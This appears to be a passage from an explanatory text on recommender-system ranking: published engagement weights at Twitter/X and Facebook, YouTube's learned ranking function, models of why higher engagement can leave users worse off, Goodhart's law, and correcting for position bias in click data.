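Multiplying the predictions favours items that do reasonably well on all of them, whereas adding lets one strong prediction make up for a weak one. Suppose video A has predictions of 0.9 for engagement and 0.1 for satisfaction, and video B has 0.5 and 0.4. With weights of 1, adding puts A ahead by 1.0 to 0.9, while multiplying puts B ahead by 0.20 to 0.09.

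### The weights Twitter published

The core of Twitter's engagement formula is a weighted sum. The formula multiplies the predicted probability that a user will take each action on a post by that action's weight, then adds the results. Twitter released much of the code behind its main feed in March 2023, a few months before it became X. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm*, no major social media platform had published its engagement formula before.

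*How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works* points out that Twitter's main code held only placeholder weights of zero, and that the real values were in a separate repository for training the model. A like had a weight of 0.5 and a repost 1. A reply was worth 27 reposts when *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, described the release. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists a revised set, with a weight of 13.5 for a reply and a further 75 if the post's author responded to it.

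This example uses two invented posts and only two actions, likes and replies. Post P is a photograph of a friend's new puppy, with a 10% chance of a like and a 0.5% chance of a reply. Post Q is a provocative claim about cyclists, with a 3% chance of each.

$$\text{P: } 0.10 \times 0.5 + 0.005 \times 13.5 = 0.1175$$

$$\text{Q: } 0.03 \times 0.5 + 0.03 \times 13.5 = 0.42$$

Q ranks well above P, although more than three times as many people would like P. With the weight on a like kept at 0.5, P would rank first only if the weight on a reply were below 1.4. Even if all four probabilities were right, the order would still depend on how much Twitter valued replies relative to likes.

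According to Twitter's notes on the code, engineers originally set the weights so that each action contributed about the same amount to the average score. If people like 2% of the posts they see and reply to 0.1%, a reply needs 20 times the weight of a like to have equal influence. Giving a reply 27 times the weight of a like therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the company valued it 27 times as highly. Giving rare actions as much influence as common ones is still a choice, and engineers later adjusted the weights to improve what the notes call platform metrics.

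### What X's code shows now

X released new ranking code in January 2026, built around a transformer, the kind of network used in large language models (PPC Land, *X's algorithm source code drops*). In August it released the weights for different signals, in an update that made the public code 10 to 15 times larger, according to a TechCrunch report carried by Slashdot. Business Insider's Truman Dickerson identified the main values, which Social Media Today summarises. The table compares them with the revised 2023 weights.

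| Predicted action | Twitter, 2023 | X, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Copy the post's link | Not listed | 20 |
| Block the author | −74, one prediction for all three | −31 |
| Tap "not interested" | as above | −43 |
| Mute the author | as above | −59 |
| Report the post | −369 | −234 |

*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's walk through the August code, explains that the formula adds 0.5 times the chance that this particular viewer will like the post and subtracts 234 times the chance that they will report it. It doesn't count reports that other people have already made. People soon divided 234 by 0.5 and wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. For someone with a 5% chance of liking a post and a 0.01% chance of reporting it, the like adds 0.025 and the report takes away 0.0234, so the two nearly cancel.

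Negative predictions can easily reverse a ranking. With the August weights, P scores 0.075 and Q scores 0.165, but P moves ahead if Q's predicted chance of being reported is more than about 1 in 2,600 higher than P's. This helps protect viewers from posts they would find bad enough to report, but does much less about posts that annoy them into replying.

The model makes about 60 predictions for each post, including how many seconds the viewer will spend on it. The system multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds the results. Each predicted second has a weight of 0.004, so 125 seconds add as much to the score as a like predicted with certainty. The system then adjusts the total. Posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow keep 75% of their score. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5%, a third keeps 43.75%, and later ones fall towards a floor of 25%. Another step spreads out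 posts that are too similar. The system picks 50 posts from a few thousand candidates and shows about 35, because later checks remove some.

That summer, X increased the weight its ranking gave to predicted replies on friends' posts. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, wrote on 18 August that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to people seeing ragebait, because angry replies brought them more of it. He said that a "15x boost" for friends' posts, introduced a month earlier, had sharply reduced ragebait. Engadget quoted him in *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*, published after researchers had found that X's feed amplified posts at odds with users' stated values. In the published code, the boost adds 15 to the ordinary reply weight of 5, making the weight four times as large, and applies only to original posts by the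 viewer's mutual followers. The change may well have helped by replacing some of strangers' provocations with friends' posts, but outsiders can't check how much.

X has kept adjusting the weights. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a user's reading of the code from early December, finds that the weight on "not interested" has moved in steps from −43.2 in August to −55.72. The weight on a like rose from 0.5 to 0.708 over the same period, so "not interested" went from about 86 times a like to about 79. Mick describes the penalty as growing, which has been true since early November. The same release also checks whether a post is labelled as pushing people to reply and, according to X's description, gives labelled posts no credit for predicted replies. Mick thinks this rule is probably live but could not confirm it, because the last switch is missing from the public code.

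That missing switch is a small example of what X still withholds. Anyone can read the weights, but a weight's effect depends on the probabilities it multiplies, which come from a model's predictions about real users. A weight of 20 on copied links has a large effect if the typical prediction is 1% and almost none if it is 0.001%. In October Musk described new models that predict how long people spend on a post and whether they read it to the end. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) notes that X had not explained how much influence these would have beside the existing signals. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* also questions whether releasing part of the code makes things clearer, since the role of X's Grok model in prioritising posts remains uncertain.

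### Facebook's points for comments and reshares

Facebook had run into the problem with replies years earlier. In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that its News Feed would favour "meaningful social interactions" between people over videos and articles they watched or read passively. He said he expected time spent on Facebook and some measures of engagement to fall, but the remaining time to be more valuable. Adam Mosseri, who then ran News Feed, warned publishers that many of them would reach fewer people, though posts that started conversations would lose less of their reach.

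In the *Wall Street Journal*'s *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead*, Hagey and Horwitz (2021) report the points that Facebook gave each type of interaction to measure success. The figures come from internal documents that former employee Frances Haugen took from the company. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a substantial comment or a reshare with a message earned 30. Facebook then multiplied these points by a factor that depended on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. Before that multiplication, a 1% chance of a substantial comment is worth 0.3 points, more than the 0.2 points for a 20% chance of a like.

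The documents also show a motive that Facebook had not made public. Through 2017 users had been commenting, liking and resharing less, and staff were worried about the decline. Facebook's talk of well-being could still have been sincere, since the same change could serve well-being and reverse the decline, but this motive meant that a fall in comments would count as a failure even if people were happier.

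Publishers noticed the effect quickly. Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, wrote to Facebook that divisive material was doing unusually well. One of his examples was a post about things white people are guilty of saying, which drew thousands of comments and shares. BuzzFeed's posts about animals and self-care, meanwhile, struggled. Facebook's data scientists took the complaint seriously and wrote of "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news. They found that misinformation, toxic posts and violent content were especially common among reshares, which the new system favoured.

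Political parties told Facebook's researchers something similar. According to a report from April 2019, one Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from 50% to 80% negative, and blamed the algorithm change. Some European parties said they had shifted their policy positions towards what did well on the platform. These are the parties' own accounts, and parties have a reason to blame Facebook for their attack posts. Still, the complaints came from several countries and fit what the scoring system rewarded. They also show that the weights changed what people chose to post, which no test of prediction accuracy would detect.

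Facebook reduced some of the weights over the next few years. Merrill and Oremus (2021) report in the *Washington Post*'s *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* that each emoji reaction had counted for five likes since 2017. Facebook cut this to four in 2018 and to one and a half in 2020. By 2019 its researchers had found that angry reactions were much more frequent on misinformation and low-quality news, but a proposal to weight emotions differently stalled, partly because managers were wary of ranking one emotion above another. In September 2020 the company set the weight on anger to zero and made "love" and "sad" worth two likes each. Data scientists then found that users saw less misinformation and disturbing content, while their activity on Facebook did not change.

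That last result is stronger evidence than the complaints because it follows a specific change to a weight. It also suggests that Facebook could have made the change earlier with little loss of engagement. Other changes did threaten engagement. In spring 2020, Facebook stopped boosting political and health posts according to how many comments and reshares they were likely to gather as they spread. Staff wanted to extend this to other subjects. According to an internal summary, Zuckerberg did not want to go ahead if it meant a material loss of "meaningful social interactions", which Facebook was by then measuring. In August 2021, the company said it was expanding tests that put less emphasis on predicted comments and shares for political content.

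Facebook told the *Journal* that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, and that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the platform existed. Lars Backstrom, a vice-president of engineering, said that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation and that the company had a team to track those down. Facebook's first claim is true, but its researchers had made a weaker claim, that the weights rewarded outrage on Facebook. The company did not dispute the weights themselves.

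### Choosing the numbers

Engineers typically choose these weights through A/B tests rather than by calculating what a comment is worth to anyone. They compare results on company-level measures such as daily users, time spent or survey satisfaction. A team might give one group of users a reply weight of 5 and another a weight of 8, then keep whichever does better on those measures. Managers may then overrule the result or set a weight for policy reasons.

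Tuning by hand is impractical when there are many weights. If X tried only three values for each of its 60 or so weights, there would be about $4 \times 10^{28}$ combinations. Companies can search automatically instead, often with Bayesian optimisation. This method starts by testing a few sets of weights on different groups of users. It then fits a statistical model that estimates the results of untested sets and how uncertain each estimate is. It next tests a set whose estimate is either good or very uncertain, and repeats the process. Wu and colleagues cite Meta, Pinterest and Kuaishou as users of hand-designed formulas tuned by automated search, and YouTube worked the same way before 2024.

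A search of this kind needs a single measure to improve, or one measure plus limits on the others. If the measure is time spent, it will find weights that increase time spent. Suppose one set of weights raises time spent by 0.3% and lowers survey satisfaction by 0.2%, and another does the reverse. The search can't rank the two sets until someone decides how much extra time spent would make up for a given drop in satisfaction.

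### A combination learned from data

YouTube's Learned Ranking Function replaces the hand-designed formula with small neural networks, about 10,000 parameters in all, that learn from what users did over the past few days. It combines predictions such as click rate and watch time with facts about the viewer and the video. It mainly optimises a measure of how satisfied people are with what they watch.

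The system assumes that a viewer looks down the list one video at a time. At each video she clicks, gives up on the list, or moves on to the next. If $p_{\text{click}}$ and $p_{\text{leave}}$ are the probabilities of clicking and giving up, the best order for a single objective comes from ranking by

$$\frac{p_{\text{click}}}{p_{\text{click}} + p_{\text{leave}}} \times \text{lift}$$

where the lift is the extra future satisfaction from a click, compared with what she would have got from YouTube anyway. The fraction is the chance that, if her search ends at this video, it ends with a click.

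The chance that a viewer gives up can change which video should come first. Suppose video A has a 10% chance of a click, a 10% chance of making the viewer give up, and a lift of 4. Video B has a 5% chance of a click, a 1% chance of making the viewer give up, and a lift of 3. Multiplying click rate by lift gives 0.40 for A and 0.15 for B, which ranks A first. The formula above gives 2.0 for A and 2.5 for B, which ranks B first. With A first, 80% of viewers continue to B, so the list is worth 0.40 + 0.80 × 0.15, or 0.52. With B first, 94% continue to A, so it is worth 0.15 + 0.94 × 0.40, or 0.526. This slight gain is repeated over an enormous number of lists.

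Wu and his colleagues tested the parts one at a time in experiments lasting weeks. A first version, which multiplied click rate by lift, beat the old formula by 0.21% on YouTube's long-term satisfaction measure, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04% to 0.38%. The largest gain, another 0.66%, came from describing more accurately how people read a list, by allowing for those who give up on it. Learning the lift directly was 0.12% better than predicting its two components separately and subtracting. Overall, the improvement over the old, well-tuned formula was modest.

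YouTube also has secondary objectives, which still need weights. At first engineers kept these weights constant, but unrelated changes upset the balance between objectives. One change to the model's design moved a secondary measure by 13.15%. Engineers now specify how strongly the final score must correlate with each secondary objective, using outcomes recorded when the system promoted videos at random. The system then finds weights that meet these requirements while disturbing the main objective as little as possible. With this method, the same design change moved the secondary measure by only 1.46%. The method is good at keeping a trade-off stable, but engineers still choose the requirements and tune them in live experiments.

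## Why can more engagement leave users worse off?

Engineers who tune ranking weights with A/B tests often keep the version that people use more. The usual justification is revealed preference, an assumption that standard welfare economics also relies on. For a feed, the argument is that people choose what benefits them and the log records their choices, so a change that raises engagement must also raise benefit. Each step of this argument can fail, and the remedy depends on which one does.

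### From choices to benefits

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) ask whether a host should refill a bowl of potato crisps after a party guest absent-mindedly eats nearly all of it. The host knows only how much he ate, so she can't tell whether he loves crisps or hopes she will put the bowl out of his reach. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been the right choice.

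People's choices show what benefits them only if they have one consistent set of wants and act on it. In *Recommendation and Temptation*, Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024) argue that neither condition holds. Among other evidence, they cite a study of the DVD service Quickflix in which what customers watched differed from the preferences they had stated by queuing films.

The log is also an imperfect record of choices, partly because videos keep playing while viewers sleep. In *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, Lerman (2026) argues that models also learn some choices better than others. Quick emotional reactions are easier to predict than considered decisions because they are frequent and similar from one person to the next.

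Lerman argues for this but doesn't measure it. An invented example shows how it could bias a ranking. Suppose a user clicks on 10% of provocative posts and 10% of long articles. The model correctly predicts a 30% chance of a click for one in five provocative posts and 5% for the rest. It can't tell which articles she is more likely to click on, so it predicts 10% for each. If there are enough 30% posts to fill the screen, a ranking by predicted clicks will show her nothing else, although she clicks on both kinds equally often.

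Even if people chose well and the log recorded every choice, more engagement would not necessarily mean more benefit. A play would show that an item was better than whatever else the user might have done at that moment, but not how much better. Time spent depends on how long an item is as well as how good it is.

### A user with two systems

Kleinberg and his colleagues built a mathematical model of the crisp-eater's problem. They assume that the platform wants only to make users happy but can observe only their behaviour, so company incentives play no part in the explanation. Each user has an impulsive system 1, which reacts to the item in front of it, and a deliberate system 2, which looks ahead. The model counts only system 2's benefit as the user's utility.

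Three properties describe the content. Its value, $v$, is the average benefit of an item while system 2 is still interested. Its span, $q$, is the probability after each item that system 2 stays interested. Its moreishness, $p$, is the probability that an item appeals to system 1, in which case the user goes straight on to the next one without considering whether to leave. For each item, the user gives up $W$, the benefit she could have got by spending the time elsewhere.

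A session then has two phases. In the first, system 2 is still interested. If it has a one-in-five chance of being done after each item, this phase lasts five items on average, and in general it lasts $1/(1-q)$ items. Each of them brings a net benefit of $v - W$. In the second phase, system 2 has had enough but system 1 keeps going, for $p/(1-p)$ items on average. These bring no benefit and still cost $W$ each. Adding the phases gives the expected session length, $T$, and the expected utility, $S$:

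$$E[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

$$E[S] = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

System 2 also decides whether to open the app, anticipating what system 1 will do there. If the second formula gives a negative number, the user stays away, and her session length and utility are both zero.

In this example, the content has a value of 2 and a span of 0.8, and $W$ is 1. The user wants five items per session. The table shows what happens when the platform makes the content more moreish and changes nothing else.

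| Moreishness | Unwanted items | Session length | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 9 if she visited | 0 | 0 |

As moreishness rises from 0.5 to 0.75, the session grows from six items to eight, and the user's utility falls by half. The platform measures only session length, so it seems to be improving steadily until the user abruptly quits. Engagement is highest at a moreishness of 5/6, where the user consumes ten items and her utility is exactly zero. Kleinberg and his colleagues prove that this always happens when only moreishness varies.

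An eight-item session could also come from better content, so session length alone is not enough to distinguish the two cases. With no moreishness and a span of 0.875, the user would want all eight items, and her utility would be 8 instead of 2.

The best level of moreishness for users can be above zero, because content that grips people may also be more enjoyable. Suppose value rises with moreishness, so that $v = 2 + p$. Utility then rises from 5 to a peak of about 6.5 at a moreishness of 0.55, where sessions last about six items. A platform that maximises engagement would raise moreishness to about 0.9 and sessions to 14 or 15 items, which would again reduce the user's utility to zero.

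In this model, the user is worse off only in comparison with a better version of the platform. She is never worse off than she would be without the platform, because she correctly foresees the outcome and stays away if it is bad. Someone who misjudges how an evening on the app will go, or who opens it out of habit, could end up worse off than she would be without it.

Livella, Bolis and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives*, simulated users who learn partly by habit and partly by planning. When the recommender maximised engagement, users mostly settled into compulsive use if most content was addictive for them. If most content was not addictive for them, they gradually left the platform for healthier activities. The simulations used no human data, so they show that this split is possible but not how common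 it is.

Showing more choices on the screen can also leave users worse off. Kleinberg and his colleagues extend the model to a page of thumbnails, any of which may appeal to system 1. If each thumbnail has a 10% chance of setting off an impulsive choice, a page of ten does so about 65% of the time. A longer list also gives system 2 better options. Maximising engagement therefore tends to produce a longer list than is best for the user, though there are exceptions.

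### When engagement finds nearly the best content

Maximising engagement works well if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly the same value. Suppose moreishness never exceeds $m$, and the value of every item is within $d$ of some typical value $v_0$. Kleinberg and his colleagues prove that the utility lost by maximising engagement is at most

$$2dT + \frac{m(v_0 + d)}{1-m}$$

where $T$ is the expected session length with the best content. If $m$ and $d$ are both 0.05, $v_0$ is 2 and $T$ is 5, the loss is at most about 0.6. A user who could have had a utility of 5 would get at least 4.4. Without system 1, longer sessions of equally valuable content simply mean that people want more of it.

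They also prove that when the most engaging content differs from the best content, the most engaging content must either be more moreish or have a longer span and a lower value. The second possibility doesn't involve system 1. For example, one short video might solve the problem of the cyclist with the squeaky brake. The video has a value of 6 and a span of zero, because she is done after watching it, so her utility is 5. A four-part series has a value of 2 per part and a span of 0.75. She watches four parts on average, and her utility is 4. The series gets more engagement because it takes longer to solve her problem. She has made no impulsive choices, and a reminder to take a break wouldn't help her.

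### Recommending only what is good for people

Anwar and his colleagues explain that even if engagement is a poor guide to benefit, recommending whatever benefits people most can also fail, because people may not watch it. One of them ordered *Lawrence of Arabia*, which lasts nearly four hours, as a first DVD from Netflix, returned it unwatched four months later, and finally saw it on a 15-hour flight with little else to do.

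In their model each item has an enrichment, $u$, which is what the user truly wants to maximise, and a temptation, $t$, which is its immediate pull. She picks the option with the highest score:

$$\lambda u + (1-\lambda) t$$

The weight $\lambda$ describes how much enrichment counts when she chooses. Here are four invented options for a user whose $\lambda$ is 0.4:

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
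|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 9 | 2 | 4.8 |
| Good comedy | 6 | 6 | 6.0 |
| Trashy thriller | 2 | 9 | 6.2 |
| Scrolling on another app | 1 | 8 | 5.2 |

If the platform recommends only the documentary, she scrolls instead and gets an enrichment of 1. If it recommends the comedy, she watches it and gets 6. If it adds the thriller, she watches that instead of the comedy and gets only 2. The best recommendation also depends on what she would otherwise be doing. Revising for an exam, with an enrichment of 10 and a temptation of 1, would score 4.6. She would stop revising even for the documentary, so the platform would help her most by recommending nothing.

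This applies better to films and long videos, where people choose what to watch, than to feeds, where seeing a post is nearly the same as consuming it.

### Popular items and niche items

Engagement can also mislead a platform when no user is impulsive. Suppose 80% of users like only popular items, while the other 20% like both popular and niche items. On any evening, a popular item has a 50% chance of being better than a user's other options, and she gains 1 when it is. For the 20%, a niche item has the same chance but a gain of 10. For everyone else, it is never better than their other options. Each screen has room for two items, and users always pick the better one.

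Two popular items will get a play from 75% of users, since the chance that neither appeals is one in four. Two niche items would get a play from 75% of the minority. If the platform knew who was in the minority, showing them either pair would produce the same engagement, but their average gain would be 7.5 with the niche items and 0.75 with the popular ones. The log would miss this difference because it records that a user chose an item over the alternatives, but not how much the user gained.

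The platform doesn't know at first who likes niche items, and finding out reduces plays. If it shows everyone one item of each kind, engagement falls from 75% to 50% among the majority and stays at 75% among the minority. Learning the minority's tastes would never recover the lost plays, so a platform that counts only plays has no reason to experiment. It will show everyone popular items, and some users will miss what they would have valued most.

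The remedy is to mix the two kinds of item for a while and then personalise. Minority users each have a 50% chance of picking the niche item on each mixed screen, so the platform will have identified about 97% of them after five screens. By then, each majority user will have played 1.25 fewer items on average, a loss of about a third of 1% over 500 screens. The more weight a platform gives to the future, the closer this policy comes to the best possible result for both engagement and benefit, even though the platform never measures benefit.

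The policy has limits. A platform that cares mainly about this week's figures will notice the initial loss but not the later gain. Mixing also needs a screen with several items, so that people can still choose something popular. A feed that plays one video at a time has to give the whole slot to the unfamiliar item. The platform also needs some idea of which unfamiliar items are worth trying. Above all, the policy relies on people choosing what they value more. If the second item is a trashy thriller instead of a treasured documentary, the people who choose it may only be those it tempts, rather than a minority who value it more.

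### Steering the algorithm by refusing

Some users try to correct their recommendations by deliberately skipping items they would otherwise have watched. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, analyses when this benefits them. In the model, system 2 decides whether to start an item, and system 1 determines how long the user stays with it. The platform maximises engagement and uses each acceptance or refusal to infer what kind of user it has.

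One of Shirali's examples is a listener who wants calm music while she works but is also a fan of a singer whose songs distract her. The singer's songs keep her listening for longer, so the platform prefers to play them. Say each is worth 4 to her during working hours, and calm music is worth 5. If she accepts the singer, the platform has no reason to offer anything else, and she gets 4 every time. If she refuses, she gets nothing from the first recommendation and 5 from each one after that. After five recommendations she has 20 either way, so refusing pays only if she looks further ahead than that. In general, her horizon must be longer than

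$$\frac{r_b}{r_b - r_a}$$

where $r_b$ is the reward from the item she really wants and $r_a$ is the reward from the tempting one. If the singer's songs were worth 4.9, the critical horizon would be 50 recommendations. It is longest when the two items are almost equally good, which is also when she has the least to gain from steering. A user who doesn't look far enough ahead does best by her own lights to accept everything, and so ends up serving the platform's objective. Her loss grows with every recommendation, whereas a patient user pays once.

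Other people's behaviour matters as well. The platform bases its first guess on data from all its users, so the listener has to make sacrifices to steer it only if people with her tastes are too few to influence that guess. If there are enough of them, and they have refused the tempting item often enough, the platform will offer calm music from the start. The refusal rate needed depends on how long each item keeps them listening. If the singer keeps them listening for 30 minutes and calm music for 10, they must accept the singer less than a third of the time.

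Shirali then adds a button that costs the user a little effort and tells the platform she isn't interested. If the effort costs her $c$, and the two items hold her for $\ell_a$ and $\ell_b$ minutes, the critical horizon becomes

$$\frac{r_b - r_a \ell_b/\ell_a + c}{r_b - r_a}$$

In the music example, with a cost of 0.1, the horizon falls from 5 recommendations to about 3.8. The button helps because she can press it to show what she prefers and still accept some of the tempting songs, so she no longer has to give up the singer completely.

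The model assumes that users know what each item is worth to them and that the algorithm is given their strategies, so real users would probably find steering harder. It also leaves out creators, who might change what they make in response. Still, it supports offering a "not interested" button and acting on the clicks. It also shows that such controls help people with poor foresight least, because they are the least likely to make the effort of steering, even though they most need a different feed.

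### Where Goodhart's law fits

People often sum up all these problems with Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The economist Charles Goodhart's original version, from a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, was narrower. It held that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, keep the idea of collapse and distinguish four ways it can happen. Each has a counterpart in recommendation:

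| Variant | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting high scores also selects for error in the measure | The video with the highest watch time is partly there because it is long or because people fell asleep |
| Extremal | The relationship changes at extreme values | Value and moreishness rise together, but beyond a moreishness of 0.55 utility falls |
| Causal | An intervention moves the measure without moving the goal | Autoplay adds minutes but no benefit |
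| Adversarial | Someone with other aims exploits the measure | Creators pad their videos to collect watch time |

The law describes what happens when a platform optimises a proxy, but not why the proxy was imperfect, which the two-system model explains. The law also doesn't cover every case in which engagement fails. With popular and niche items, a play doesn't show how much the user gained, whether or not the platform optimises anything, so there is no relationship between the two for optimisation to weaken.

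Optimising a proxy does not always do harm. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) treats a measure as the true goal plus a random discrepancy. If the discrepancy follows a normal, bell-shaped distribution, the law is very weak. Manheim and Garrabrant explain that in that case, high-scoring options are still better than average, though not as good as their scores suggest. If extreme discrepancies are more common than extreme values of the goal, the law can be strong, meaning that among the highest scores, a higher score goes with a worse result. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop the assumption that the goal and the discrepancy are independent, and find that dependence between them doesn't change the result when extreme values of both are rare.

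Watch time has a long tail of unusually long viewings, which makes it plausible that more engagement can leave users worse off. Whether it does depends on the tail of the gap between watch time and benefit, which the log doesn't contain.

### Who decides which choices count?

All of this allows outsiders to overrule what people choose to do. Kleinberg and his colleagues assume that system 2's preferences are the ones that count, but others might not. A nurse who watches an hour of silly clips after a night shift may be getting what she wants, and calling her choice impulsive could be a way of disapproving of the clips. Anwar and his colleagues avoid defining enrichment, which makes their model more flexible but leaves whoever applies it to decide what counts as enriching.

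Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, offer economists a more cautious standard that never overrules choice. It counts one option as better than another only if people never choose the second when the first is available. Suppose the nurse picks clips at night and a documentary on her day off, with both available each time, and never picks the shopping channel when either is on offer. The standard would rank both above the shopping channel but would not determine which of the two is better for her. It keeps other people's tastes from deciding what is good for her, but it gives no ranking in exactly those cases where what she engages with differs from what she would choose on reflection.

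Reflective judgements have their own faults, so treating survey answers as the truth would replace one questionable assumption with another. Guilt may make someone regret an evening she enjoyed, or she may rate a film by what she thinks it deserves rather than by how much she enjoyed it. In later solo work, Bernheim argues that measuring well-being directly also runs into serious conceptual difficulties.

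Engagement also often tracks value, because people mostly skip what bores or misleads them. Minimising regret would be a bad target too, since a platform with no users would meet it. The two-system model supports a narrower criticism, that engagement is a reliable sign of value for some content but not for the rest, and that the log alone isn't enough to tell which is which.

### Data that could tell the explanations apart

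A platform could estimate how moreish its content is by asking people how much they meant to consume. In the two-system model, people consume $p/(1-p)$ more items than they wanted, where $p$ is the moreishness. If they wanted five items and consumed eight, the difference is three, so $p$ is 0.75. The answers would be rough, but asking about different kinds of content would show which kinds keep people consuming longest after they wanted to stop.

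Satisfaction surveys can be falsely reassuring when they compare long sessions with short ones. With a value of 2, a span of 0.8 and a moreishness of 0.75, the model gives an average utility of 1 for one-item sessions and about 1.7 for eight-item sessions, so users would report being happier after longer sessions. Yet removing the moreishness would raise average utility across all sessions from 2 to 5. A better test is whether a change that lengthens sessions also improves the survey answers.

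Kleinberg and his colleagues also suggest inserting breaks into a feed. A break should hardly affect people who still want more, but it gives those who keep scrolling because of system 1 a chance to leave. If many people leave straight after a break, the content is probably moreish. Similarly, if autoplay raises viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, gossip is probably more moreish. Platforms can also track how many people visit, since longer sessions among fewer visitors suggest that the feed is compelling some users to stay and driving others away.

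Anwar and his colleagues use ratings and choices together to identify tempting items. They assume that people give more weight to enrichment when they rate an item than when they pick one, so an item that people choose often but rate poorly is likely to be tempting. Their recommender did better than ones that ignored temptation, in simulations and on MovieLens, a public set of film ratings. The method's assumption about ratings is reasonable but would fail for someone who rates films carelessly.

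Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, look instead at when people come back. In their model, the rate at which a user visits at a given moment is

$$\mu + \sum_{\text{past visits}} \left( a_1 b_1 e^{-b_1 s} + a_2 b_2 e^{-b_2 s} \right)$$

where $\mu$ is her ordinary rate and $s$ is the time since each past visit. The first term inside the brackets is the pull of gratification, and the second is the pull of usefulness. The numbers $a_1$ and $a_2$ are how many further visits each pull will prompt on average, and $b_1$ and $b_2$ are how fast the pulls fade. Gratification fades faster, so an evening of gossip might bring someone back the next morning, while a good repair video might bring her back the next time her bicycle breaks. Under mild conditions, visit times contain enough information to separate the two.

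This approach has so far been tested only on synthetic data. The model also leaves out long-term addiction, in which people may keep returning whatever their visits are like, so a lasting compulsion could be mistaken for usefulness.

None of these tests would reveal the problem with niche items. Users who would prefer niche items aren't stuck in a session, don't regret their sessions and may return regularly, because popular items are still better than nothing. To find out what these users are missing, a platform would have to show them niche items beside popular ones and then ask how much they valued what they chose.

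## How do the system's own choices distort its data?

An engagement log records users' responses only to the items the system chose to show, in the positions where it showed them. A new model trained on the log therefore learns some of the old system's choices along with the users' tastes.

### Clicks that depend on position

People click more on items near the top of a list, even when those items are no better than the ones below. This is position bias. The usual correction comes from work on search results, and *To Model or to Intervene* sets out the simple model behind it. *To Model or to Intervene* (2019) assumes that a person first sees an item or misses it, and clicks only if she sees it and judges it relevant:

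$$P(\text{click}) = P(\text{seen}) \times P(\text{click} \mid \text{seen})$$

Suppose two videos about squeaky bicycle brakes are equally appealing, and 10% of the people who notice either one will click on it. The system puts one at the top of the list, where 80% of people notice it, and the other in fifth place, where 20% do. After 10,000 showings each, the top video has 800 clicks, a rate of 8%, and the other has 200, a rate of 2%. A model trained on the raw log would score the top video four times as high.

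Dividing each click rate by the chance of being seen gives 8%/0.8 = 10% at the top and 2%/0.2 = 10% in fifth place. In training, engineers get the same result by weighting the clicks. A click at the top counts as 1/0.8, or 1.25 clicks, and a click in fifth place counts as 1/0.2, or five clicks. *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (2016) builds this weighting into a ranking model that can learn from biased clicks.

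The correction magnifies noise, especially for videos lower in the list. If each video had only 100 showings, one stray click would raise the estimate for the top video by 1.25 percentage points and the estimate for the fifth by 5. The correction also requires an accurate estimate of how likely people are to see each position. If engineers put the chance at 10% for fifth place when it is really 20%, they will think the video there is twice as appealing as it is. They can estimate these chances by shuffling some lists at random. If the same videos get four times as many clicks at the top as in fifth place, people are four times as likely to see a video at the top.

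Jeunen (2023) points out in *A Probabilistic Position Bias Model for Short-Video Recommendation Feeds* that every interface needs its own estimate of how likely a user is to see each item. On an app that plays one clip at a time, the chance of seeing the tenth clip is roughly the chance that the user hasn't closed the app by then.

YouTube's 2019 ranker dealt with position differently. Zhao and colleagues thought that viewing habits and the popularity of videos changed too fast from day to day for the weighting method. They added a second, much smaller network, which they called a shallow tower, beside the main one. It takes in the position where a video appeared and the type of device, because position matters more on some screens than on others. The two networks' outputs are added before the total becomes a probability:

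$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_{\text{main}} + z_{\text{position}})}}$$

If a video at the top of the list got more clicks than its content would suggest, training can attribute the excess to $z_{\text{position}}$ instead of raising $z_{\text{main}}$. The live system treats the position as missing for every new candidate it ranks, so $z_{\text{main}}$ determines the order. The engineers also hid the position in 10% of training examples to stop the model from relying on it too heavily.

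In live tests, the small network raised YouTube's engagement measure by 0.24%. Giving the main network the position as an input lowered it by 0.07%, and training the main network to ignore position raised it by 0.01%. Correcting for position is difficult with any such method because a working ranker puts better videos higher up. Click rates at YouTube fell steadily from the first place to the ninth, partly because of position and partly because the lower videos were less relevant. A model can easily mistake the effect of one for the effect of the other. *Nudging neural click prediction models to pay attention to position*, by Karra Taniskidou, Zhao and Murray, uses synthetic data to show how hard it is to separate the two.

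### Training on the last round's recommendations

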